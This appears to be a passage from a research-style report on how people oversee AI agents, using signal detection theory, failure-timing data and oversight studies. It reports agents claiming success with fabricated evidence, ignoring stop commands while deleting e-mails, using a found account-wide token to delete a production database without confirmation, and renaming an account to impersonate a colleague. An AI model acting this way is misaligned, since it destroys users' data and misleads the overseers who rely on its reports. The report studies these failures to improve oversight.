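Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the trick when overseeing the agent in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, no difference in 4 and a worse result in 2. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a result by about 9 percentage points, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

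The 85% average also includes tricks that the agent avoided by itself. When the researchers first tested Operator alone, it avoided the trick in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, people had nothing to catch in those 11 tasks and would have scored 100% by letting the video run. In the five tasks where the agent asked, which are the first five in the table, people avoided the trick 54% of the time on average, so they let it through nearly half the time. That is a better estimate of how well they oversaw the agent, though it comes from only about 55 viewings.

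This result still may not measure how well participants recognised the trick. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulation they had not identified. They reported noticing no trick in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. Since every website contained a trick, any stop counted as a success, and the study cannot show how often the same people would have stopped an agent on a website without one.

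The websites were simulated, the personal details were fictional, and viewers could not correct a video halfway through as they could a real agent. Operator has also changed since, so the study is more useful as evidence about overseers than about agents. Newer work on a different task is consistent with the study's findings. In interviews with 12 people before its main experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* found that lapses in oversight often occur without the user noticing. The main experiment, with a coding agent, included correct work as well as hidden and visible faults, a comparison the website study lacked.

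## How late can an interruption come and still help?

An interruption can be correct and still come too late to help much. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a director at Meta who saw an agent called OpenClaw begin deleting her e-mails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and shut the program down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 e-mails. Her interruption counts as a hit because it was warranted, but it saved only the e-mails that the agent had not yet reached.

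### When a failing run is lost

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the HiSentinel study, marks three steps in each failing run. In its example, an agent running GPT-5 has to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder where the Git software tracks changes.

| Step | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that leads to the final failure, identified in hindsight. It need not be the agent's first error. | Step 2: the command to enter the repository fails without any message, and the agent assumes that it worked. |
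| Lock-in | The step after which the agent never gets back on course by itself. | Step 6: the agent starts building the site in the wrong folder. |
| First visible sign | The first output that shows something is wrong. | Step 23: Git reports that the folder is not a repository. |

Between steps 7 and 22, a person watching would have seen the agent writing web pages, as it had been told to do.

Lock-in describes only what the agent went on to do, and Zhao and colleagues note that it does not prove recovery was impossible. A person who stopped the website run at step 23 could probably have moved the finished pages into the repository. An interruption after lock-in can still rescue a run if the person knows something the agent does not. The study does not show how often this would work, because nobody interrupted these runs.

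### The timing in 1,184 failed runs

The agents worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, where a program tests only the final result. The researchers combined seven models with three scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and analysed 1,794 runs across 89 tasks. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each failed run, and two people checked them. The models date from 2025, so current agents may fail at different points.

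Half of the failed runs had a decisive error by step 7 and had reached lock-in by about step 12. Visible signs of failure, where there were any, typically appeared at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

Within a run, a monitor had a median of only one step to act between the error and lock-in, although these figures are five steps apart. For example, if three runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 12 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 13, the median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in is at step 12, but the gaps are 10, 1 and 1, with a median of 1. In the real data, 39% of runs locked in at the decisive error itself, so even a fast reaction would have been too late. Another 239 runs (20%) stayed recoverable for more than ten steps, which would have been long enough for a slow reaction to help.

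After lock-in, 18% of the failed runs ended quickly. The other 82% carried on without making progress:

| What the agent mostly did after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median further steps | Share of all steps after lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 18% | 2 | 4% |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 | 39% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 | 29% |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 9 | 15% |
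| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 | 13% |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem or repeated themselves made up 39% of the failed runs but 68% of the wasted steps. The real waste may be larger, because the researchers left out runs that timed out, which were probably among the longest.

Waiting for the agent to report back is risky too. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated some evidence of success, usually at or after lock-in. A user who looked only at the final message could have mistaken such a run for a success.

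### What an early stop saves

The table below follows an imaginary run with median values throughout. It lasts 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7, lock-in at step 12 and the first visible sign at step 16. The last column uses the rule from the second section, *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *W*), where *W* is the number of steps saved and *G* is the number of steps lost by stopping a good run by mistake, assumed to be five.

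| The user stops the agent after | Steps already spent since the error | Steps saved | Stopping pays if the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Step 12 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Step 16 | 9 | 11 | 31% |
| Step 20 | 13 | 7 | 42% |

A user who stops the agent at the first visible sign of the error saves 11 of the 20 steps that follow it. Stopping at step 20 saves only 7. As the run goes on, fewer steps remain to be saved, so a user needs more confidence to justify an interruption. The table counts only saved steps, but an early stop may also rescue the run, which would make it worth more.

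But stopping at the first error would be a mistake, because it would interrupt not only every failing run but also the 71% of successful runs in which the agent made an error and recovered. If the agent failed 20% of the time, only 26% of the interruptions would stop a run that was going to fail. Half of the successful recoveries took no more than five steps, whereas failed attempts at recovery took a median of 12. Waiting about five steps would avoid many false alarms, but in most runs the monitor would miss the chance to act before lock-in.

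Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognise lock-in as it happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs, half of which had failed, without knowing how they ended. When it said that a run had passed lock-in, it was right 82% of the time. But it found only 18% of such runs when it knew just the name of the task, and 29% when it also knew the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. Knowing the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. Users usually know what they asked for, so they may have an advantage in these cases, but the experiment did not include people.

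Evidence of a mistake is sometimes available before a run visibly fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure appeared, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. A person reading the record might have noticed it, but the labels came from a model that knew every run had failed, and no human checked them.

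Stopping an agent early doesn't guarantee success either. In *ReplayRCA*, some early interventions left the worker free to make the same mistake later. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that in 56 of their 95 runs, returning the agent to the moment before the error would have led it to repeat the error, because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping. The person has to correct the fault as well as stop the agent.

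### Slow waste and fast harm

Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run, from a simulated software company, that contains both kinds of damage. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A user who interrupted during the first half of the wait could have saved most of those turns. But stopping the agent then would not have restored the account's original name, which the agent had changed in a single action before the wait began.

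A deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was over much faster. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. In 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with its login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. It decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its recent backups, and according to Crane the deletion took nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

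Railway's own report, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the deletion. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole Railway account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately. The backups also seemed to be gone. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

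Nine seconds is less than half the length of a median Claude Code turn, which Baumann and colleagues put at about 20 seconds. Even a quick user might have been unable to prevent the deletion, because stopping the agent does not cancel a request that Railway has already received. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. That detail comes from one secondary account, so it is less certain than the deletion itself.

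In the website example, lock-in depended on whether the agent would notice its mistake, while at PocketOS, the chance of undoing the deletion depended on what Railway allowed. A 48-hour delay lets people reverse the same deletion even if nobody is watching when it happens. For fast and destructive actions, a delay or a confirmation step probably helps more than asking people to watch more closely.

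### What incident records can show

The e-mail and PocketOS cases are among the 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots. They rated 453 of the incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the system kept working between contacts with a person. One incident can count as several kinds of failure.

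| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real opportunity to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Somebody tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and this failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |

The 152 undetected failures are 22% of the publicly reported incidents in the collection. This is not the share of agents' errors that people fail to notice, because errors that users catch early rarely become news and errors that nobody discovers cannot enter a database. The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that about 230 incidents are missing.

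The 42 incidents include only failed attempts to regain control, so the 25 low-autonomy cases in the bottom row don't show how often agents ignore their users. In the most common pattern among the 25, the system carried on after the user objected, though some of the cases may have gone wrong in another way. The examples are chatbots, such as Replika, a companion app that continued making sexual advances after users had rejected them. The 17 high-autonomy cases, which include the deleted e-mails, are closer to an interrupted run.

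Nine in ten of the incidents with no time to intervene involved high autonomy, compared with a quarter of the undetected failures. This fits the idea that an agent acting alone leaves people less time to object, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences because the databases reflect what people chose to report.

### When is it the person's miss?

Under the outcome standard, any failing run that nobody stops is a miss. That is a fair way to judge the agent, software and person together. To judge the person alone, we also need to know whether they had a real chance to stop the run. The screen must have shown something that would have worried a careful user, early enough for them to read it and react, and the stop button must have worked.

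| What happened | Is it the person's miss? |
|---|---|
| A user approves a prompt that shows a plainly dangerous command. | Yes. The agent was waiting, so the user had as long as they needed. |
| A user watches an agent report for 81 turns that it is still waiting. | Yes, after the first few turns, though most of the cost is wasted time. |
| A user watches the website grow in the wrong folder. | Probably not before step 23, although an expert might have noticed that earlier commands returned nothing. Yes, if they let the agent carry on after Git reported the error. |
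| A user approves a harmless-looking command that runs a destructive script. | Only if the user had a reason to open the script and could do so. |
| An agent deletes a database in nine seconds without asking. | No, unless the user saw the agent preparing to do it. |
| An agent keeps deleting e-mails after its user tells it to stop. | No. The user interrupted, and the control failed. |

A user who switches off permission prompts and leaves the room has no chance to stop the agent, but only because they chose not to watch. It is better to record such runs as unattended than to treat them as evidence that users fail to notice problems. Whether leaving was reasonable depends on what the agent could damage and whether the user knew about that risk.

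Excluding failing runs that nobody could have stopped in time can change the hit rate considerably. The developer in the first section stopped 60 of 200 failing runs, or 30%. Suppose that in 50 of the 140 missed runs, the damage was complete before anyone could have reacted. The developer's own hit rate is then 60 of 150, or 40%, although the arrangement as a whole still catches only 30%. More careful watching could help with the other 90 missed runs, but preventing or reversing the damage in those 50 would require a delay, an undo or narrower permissions.

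## What does signal detection theory measure in a person who monitors an agent?

Signal detection theory combines a person's hit rate with their false-alarm rate to distinguish an inability to notice failures from a reluctance to interrupt. A developer who stops 60 of 200 failing runs, a hit rate of 30%, may be unable to tell that the other 140 are failing. Or the developer may doubt many of those 140 but let them continue because stopping an agent is a nuisance and the agent is usually right. In the first case the developer needs better information about what the agent is doing, and in the second a reason to object sooner.

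### Two curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory assumes that a person watching a run forms an impression of how wrong it looks, on a scale from normal to plainly broken. Failing runs look worse on average than good ones, but the impressions overlap, because some good runs look odd (an agent installs software only to check a README) and some failing runs look normal (an agent builds the right website in the wrong folder). The simplest version of the theory assumes that both sets of impressions follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The person sets a cut-off on the scale and interrupts whenever the impression exceeds it.

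The hit rate is the share of the failing-run curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the good-run curve above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that a monitor can both catch more failing runs and raise fewer false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A monitor with a d′ of 0 cannot tell failing runs from good ones. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the cut-off. It is positive if the monitor needs stronger evidence than the midpoint to object, and negative if weaker evidence is enough.

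Nobody can observe the curves, but the two rates are enough to calculate d′ and c. The function z takes a proportion and finds the point on a bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. It gives that point as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The Excel function for z is NORM.S.INV.

If the midpoint is at 0, the good runs centre on −d′/2 and the failing runs on +d′/2, with the cut-off at c. Then z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c, and z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other gives d′, and adding them gives −2c:

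d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The developer in the first section had a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since z(30%) is −0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64, d′ is about 1.12 and c about 1.08. If d′ stayed the same and c were 0, the developer would stop 142 of the 200 failing runs instead of 60, but also 230 of the 800 good ones instead of 40.

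By a formula from Stanislaw and Todorov, a developer with a d′ of 1.12 who saw a failing run and a good run side by side would correctly tell which was which 79% of the time. The same formula converts the AUROC of 0.94 that Vasudev and colleagues reported for their critic into a d′ of about 2.2. The critic was much better than this developer at telling failing runs from good ones, but it still made some agents worse. A high d′ does not rule this out, because d′ does not measure what the agent does after an interruption.

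The share of correct decisions depends on both how well a person tells the cases apart and how readily they say yes. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two people who are asked to recognise faces they saw earlier. The first recognises 84% of the old faces but also claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. They are right 84% and 74% of the time, yet both have a d′ of 2.0, because their memories are equally good and the second person says yes more readily.

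### Better agents make the same monitor look worse

The first section showed that precision falls when an agent fails less often. In the table below, the developer's d′ and c stay fixed and only the base rate changes.

| Failing runs per 1,000 | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| 50 | 15 | about 48 | 24% |
| 10 | 3 | about 50 | 6% |

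Precision can fall from 60% to 24% after a model upgrade even though the developer has not changed, and a manager who saw the drop might think the developer had become nervous or careless. A bad agent raises precision, which makes its monitor look skilled.

Automatic alarms have the same problem. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which people looked for faulty products with the help of one of two alarm systems. Half the products were faulty. The weaker system had a d′ of 1.05, close to the developer's, and 70% of its alarms were right. The stronger one had a d′ of 2.6, and 90% of its alarms were right. If only 5% of the products had been faulty, about 11% of the weaker system's alarms and 32% of the stronger one's would have been right.

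d′ may not stay fixed as agents improve, because the failures that remain may be harder to see. *ReplayRCA* found that its strongest worker's failures were largely bad luck, which leaves a monitor little to notice. If so, precision would fall further than the table shows, and part of the fall would come from a real drop in sensitivity.

### Where should the cut-off be?

The second section gave the chance of failure above which stopping a run pays. Before looking at the run, the person knows only the base rate. The impression then makes failure more or less likely, depending on how much more often failing runs give that impression than good runs do. Statisticians call this ratio the likelihood ratio. The person should interrupt when it exceeds a value called β*, where *p* is the base rate:

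β* = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses this formula for people who work with automatic warning systems. Douer and Meyer's version has minus signs because they enter costs as negative numbers.

The likelihood ratio at a person's actual cut-off is β. Stanislaw and Todorov show that its natural logarithm is half the difference between the squares of z(false-alarm rate) and z(hit rate). That expression factorises into a simple product:

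ln β = c × d′

The best criterion, c, is therefore ln β* ÷ d′. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, and correct decisions have no extra value, then β* is 800 ÷ 200, or 4, and the best c is 1.39 ÷ 1.12, or about 1.24. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, β* falls to 0.4 and the best c to about −0.82.

| Cut-off | c | Failing runs stopped | Good runs stopped | Total cost if misses count once | Total cost if misses count ten times |
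|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 1.08 | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 180 | 1,440 |
| Best if misses count once | 1.24 | 50 of 200 | 29 of 800 | 179 | about 1,530 |
| Best if misses count ten times | −0.82 | 183 of 200 | 481 of 800 | 498 | about 650 |

When misses and false alarms are equally bad, the developer's own cut-off is almost ideal. But never interrupting would give a loss of 200, and even the best cut-off improves little on that at this level of sensitivity. When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to stop about two-thirds of all runs, even though 72% of those stops are false alarms. Few people would keep this up for long, though, and the loss from a false alarm should include the time they spend on a needless stop.

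A hit is also worth less if the correction often fails. If only half of the stopped runs recover, stopping a bad run prevents half the loss on average, and the best c in the tenfold example rises from −0.82 to about −0.20.

The best cut-off also changes as agents improve. If 5% of runs fail and a missed failure is as bad as an unneeded interruption, the best c is about 2.6, and a monitor with a d′ of 1.12 should stop only about 1 of every 50 failing runs. If a missed failure is ten times as bad, the best c is about 0.6, and the monitor should stop half of the failing runs and 13% of the good ones. A person who rarely interrupts a reliable agent may therefore be acting sensibly if its failures do little harm.

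When a classifier screens actions first, Douer and Meyer recommend two cut-offs, a lower one for actions that trigger an alarm and a higher one for the rest. Suppose 1 command in 100 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 83% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's early tests of auto mode. A flagged command has a 68% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one about 0.2%. With equal stakes, β* is about 0.5 after an alarm and 580 without one, so the user should refuse a flagged command unless there is good evidence that it is safe, and approve almost anything else.

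That advice changes if a dangerous command can do hundreds of times more harm than a needless refusal. It also assumes that the user notices different things from the classifier, but Anthropic's testers seldom did.

### What the 13.6% catch rate implies

Those testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their permission prompts. Calculating d′ or c would also require their false-alarm rate. Wixted warns that testing people on only one kind of case is a common mistake. Someone who says yes to every face they were shown before may remember all of them or none, since they might also say yes to new faces.

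The nearest substitute for a false-alarm rate is the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in everyday work. Some of those refusals must be justified, so if nearly all the commands are safe, these users' false-alarm rate is at most about 3%. With a hit rate of 13.6%, d′ would be at least 0.78, since z(13.6%) is −1.10 and z(3%) is −1.88. If the false-alarm rate were exactly 3%, c would be about 1.5.

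But the two rates come from different populations, and the table shows how much the result depends on the testers' unknown false-alarm rate.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.48 | 1.84 |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 7% (the refusal rate Anthropic reported earlier in 2026) | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |

The criterion is above 1 in every row, so the testers probably needed strong evidence before they refused. Their sensitivity could be anything from zero to fairly good. If the evaluation made testers refuse more harmless commands than ordinary users do, 0.78 is too high to be a minimum.

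The drop in refusals of dangerous commands during a session, from about 17% to about 5%, is equally ambiguous. If testers wrongly refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, as it might if people stopped reading. If d′ stayed at 0.93, the false-alarm rate must have dropped from 3% to about 0.5% because testers had become less willing to refuse anything. Counting refusals of harmless commands early and late in the session would have shown which explanation was closer to the truth.

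Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in bias rather than in sensitivity. It is reasonable to guess that the testers also became more reluctant to reject commands, although approving an agent's commands differs from inspecting products.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures describe the group and may not describe any individual tester. The result would have been the same if 13.6% of the testers had read every prompt and caught the dangerous command while the rest approved without reading. Stanislaw and Todorov advise against pooling people's data unless their sensitivity and bias are similar.

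### One action or a whole run

The developer's d′ of 1.12 is for whole runs, and the testers' 0.78 is for single commands, so the two are not comparable. A monitor who checks many actions has many chances to raise a false alarm. Supervisors in *ReplayRCA* had to check an average of 17 irreversible actions each. If a person reviews that many actions in a run and wrongly objects to 1% of harmless ones, the chance of no false alarm in a good run is 0.99¹⁷, or 84%. About 16% of good runs are therefore interrupted at least once. To reduce that to 5%, the person could object to only 0.3% of harmless actions.

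Now suppose a failing run contains one harmful action among the 17, and the person objects to it 30% of the time. The chance of at least one objection in the run is 1 − 0.70 × 0.99¹⁶, or about 40%.

| Unit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 30% | 1% | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Whole run | 40% | 16% | 0.76 | 0.62 |

When we count actions, a person looks sensitive and reluctant to object. If we count runs instead, the same behavior makes them look much less sensitive and readier to object. About a quarter of the runs that count as hits do so by luck, because the person objected only to harmless actions.

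This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. In practice, someone who finds a run confusing may object several times, and someone who trusts the agent may not object at all. If all 17 decisions in each run went the same way, only 1% of good runs would have a false alarm. A per-action rate of 1% can therefore mean a per-run rate anywhere from 1% to 17%, depending on how the false alarms cluster.

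### The case for applying the theory to oversight

Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries require human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. Langer and colleagues argue that such oversight can work only if people reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They propose using signal detection theory to study what affects sensitivity and what affects response bias, a person's tendency to report an error on a given amount of evidence. In their view, features of the task, the system and the person can influence either one.

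The proposal is useful because it points to different remedies. Clearer prompts, more time and better knowledge of the code could make bad actions easier to distinguish from good ones, which raises d′. Telling people that a needless refusal does little harm could make them object sooner, which lowers c. Gaube and colleagues say that the relevant signs must be available and that the monitor must notice them and interpret them correctly. A failure in any of these would reduce d′. They also say that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect a person's judgement, and these should mainly affect c.

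Without this distinction, a company could easily misread an improvement. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that a judge's accuracy can change because they see the difference better or because they have become more suspicious. Suppose a company warns its staff that agents are dangerous, and they start refusing 30% of bad commands instead of 14%. If they also start refusing 9% of harmless commands instead of 3%, d′ has barely changed (0.80 before, 0.82 after), so the warning has made them more willing to refuse commands but hardly better at telling bad ones from harmless ones.

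Langer and colleagues point out that people cannot detect unfairness without a standard of fairness. Judging interruptions also requires a standard. Stopping a careless deletion of worthless files is a false alarm under the outcome standard but a hit under the evidence standard. Changing the standard therefore changes both d′ and c, even when the monitor behaves the same way.

Auto mode shows how much a monitor's sensitivity can depend on the task. In Anthropic's early tests, the fast filter caught 93.4% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9 and a c close to 0. Adding the slower reasoning step raised d′ to about 3.6 and c to about 0.85. The full classifier therefore blocked less readily and was probably better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, though the gain in d′ is uncertain because the tests included only 52 dangerous actions.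 When Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, the classifier's d′ on the actions it checked was about −0.1, no better than guessing. A single d′ would therefore be misleading for the classifier, and probably for people too.

Signal detection theory is old, but *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes its use in modelling human oversight of AI-assisted decisions as recent. Langer and colleagues make a theoretical case with examples, so experiments are needed to support their proposal.

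### Where the theory fits badly

The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions of good and failing runs vary equally. That is doubtful for agents, because runs can fail in many ways, some obvious and some invisible. If impressions of failing runs are spread 1.5 times as widely as those of good ones, a developer who stops 30% of failing runs and 5% of good ones has a calculated d′ of 1.12. If the same developer becomes more willing to interrupt and stops 30% of good runs and 59% of failing ones, the calculated d′ falls to 0.75, although the developer can tell the runs apart as well as before.

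Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-variance assumption particularly suspect, and researchers cannot test it with yes-or-no decisions. They can test it by asking people to rate how sure they are that a run is going wrong. Each rating level serves as a cut-off, and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each one gives a curve. The area under the curve measures sensitivity without assuming equal variances. Wixted suggests the simpler method of showing people two cases and asking which one contains the signal, which involves no cut-off. A study could do this with pairs of recorded runs, but it would not measure how readily people interrupt in ordinary use.

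The theory also assumes separate trials, each with its own decision. Permission prompts fit this assumption fairly well, but watching an agent's output scroll past does not, because there is no natural way to count the times the user was right not to interrupt. Suppose a person catches half of the errors and raises two false alarms in an hour. Dividing the hour into minutes gives a false-alarm rate of 3.3% and a d′ of about 1.8. Dividing it into ten-second intervals gives 0.6% and a d′ of about 2.5. Researchers can choose any interval, so a d′ from continuous watching means little unless they state which one they used.

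Gaube and colleagues note that people are also poor at long periods of passive monitoring, and *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory to the decline in performance over such periods. A single d′ for a two-hour session would average the person's alert and tired performance. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, acknowledge that their model has a related limit because it leaves out time and assumes that the person and the system stay the same. For agents, leaving out time also means that a stop after lock-in counts as much as one early enough to rescue the run.

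The most serious obstacle is that somebody has to know which runs were going wrong, including those that nobody stopped. The team in the first section that kept only its interrupted runs could not tell whether the developer's hit rate was 10%, 100% or somewhere in between. The z of 100% is infinite, so Wixted recommends subtracting half a case. That makes the hit rate 59.5 out of 60 and d′ about 4.1, whereas with a hit rate of 10%, d′ is 0.

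## Do people miss errors because they cannot see them or because they seldom object?

A developer who approves a destructive command may have seen nothing wrong with it, which suggests low sensitivity (d′), or may have had doubts and approved it anyway, which suggests a high criterion (c).

The two explanations predict different behaviour:

| | Low sensitivity | High criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Response to correct work | The person objects to it almost as often as to faulty work | The person hardly ever objects to it |
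| Confidence | The person is as sure about the errors they approve as about the good work they approve | The person is less sure about the errors they approve |
| Effect of encouraging objections | Hits and false alarms rise by similar amounts | Hits rise faster than false alarms |

The same person may miss some errors because they cannot see them and others because they seldom object. They may also not look at all, as when someone clicks "approve" without reading. The few experiments on people who check agents' work suggest that they mostly miss errors because they never look at anything that would reveal them. But most of these experiments counted misses more carefully than false alarms, so the question remains open.

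### How 36 people missed errors in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew some Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its solution directly into the file. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible failure, meaning that the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

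One silent defect was that a program for adding up a gym member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate varied from 1 in 12 for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 9 in 12 for the refunds. The researchers also worked out how far participants got in the 43 tasks where the defect survived:

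| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced a result that showed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 tasks, the participant never ran a test that could have revealed the defect. Reluctance to object explains little of this, since at most nine cases involved a participant noticing a sign of trouble and letting it go. Reluctance may have played a part earlier, when participants decided how hard to check. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort.

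Participants were also confident in the solutions whose defects they missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This suggests that they had seen nothing wrong, although people who dismissed a doubt may also have convinced themselves that the solution was correct before rating it.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The gap may reflect a difference in sensitivity, because better programmers know which cases to test.

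To confirm that, we would need to know how often participants changed code that was already correct, which the study does not report for its 72 correct-code tasks. It reports only that they typed and moved the cursor about as much on correct code as on silently defective code, after adjusting for time spent. If they wrongly changed correct code in 2% of tasks, a hit rate of 39% would imply a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 1.2. If they changed it in 30% of tasks, d′ would be about 0.3 and c about 0.4. The same 39% could therefore come from fairly perceptive people who seldom object or from people who can barely tell good code from bad.

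### Watching for a long time

Since the 1960s, psychologists have argued about the same ambiguity in the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's detection of occasional targets during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate trace its history in *The vigilance decrement* (2025). In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like hand and report its occasional irregular jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

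Two experiments published in 1963 supported opposite explanations. Broadbent and Gregory asked people how sure they were of each answer and concluded that the criterion for reporting a signal rises during a watch, although detections did not fall in their study. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that sometimes paused briefly and found that d′, the measure of sensitivity, fell. It fell even when people had to choose between alternatives, a method in which the criterion plays no part. Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a flash of light every 3.5 seconds and still found no fall in d′. A review by Swets in the following decade listed more than ten studies without a fall in sensitivity. Several of the studies that did find one were by Mackworth or Taylor, and these all used the same clock test.

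Some researchers explained the conflict by the pace of events. They argued that people mostly become more reluctant to report a target when events come slowly, but also lose sensitivity when events come quickly. Klein and Feltmate note that other researchers have recently questioned whether sensitivity falls at all.

One reason it is hard to tell these causes apart is that people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. Greater reluctance to object (a higher criterion) should lower both hits and false alarms, while a weaker ability to see errors (lower sensitivity) should lower hits and raise false alarms. But if the false-alarm rate starts near zero, it can't fall much, and *Beyond detection rate* points out that the two causes then look the same. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, finds that the field relies too much on hit rates. Permission prompts have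 the same problem, since users refuse only about 3% of them.

The other reason is that people may stop looking. Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that a person on watch keeps deciding whether to attend to the display. Suppose a developer reads every permission prompt, refuses 84% of the dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones. This gives a d′ of about 3.0 and a c of about 0.5. Later the developer reads only half of the prompts and approves the rest unread, so both rates halve, to 42% and 1%. Now d′ is about 2.1 and c about 1.3. By these measures the developer has become both less perceptive and more reluctant to refuse, though they judge the prompts they read as they did before.

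### Watching for something rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In an early experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

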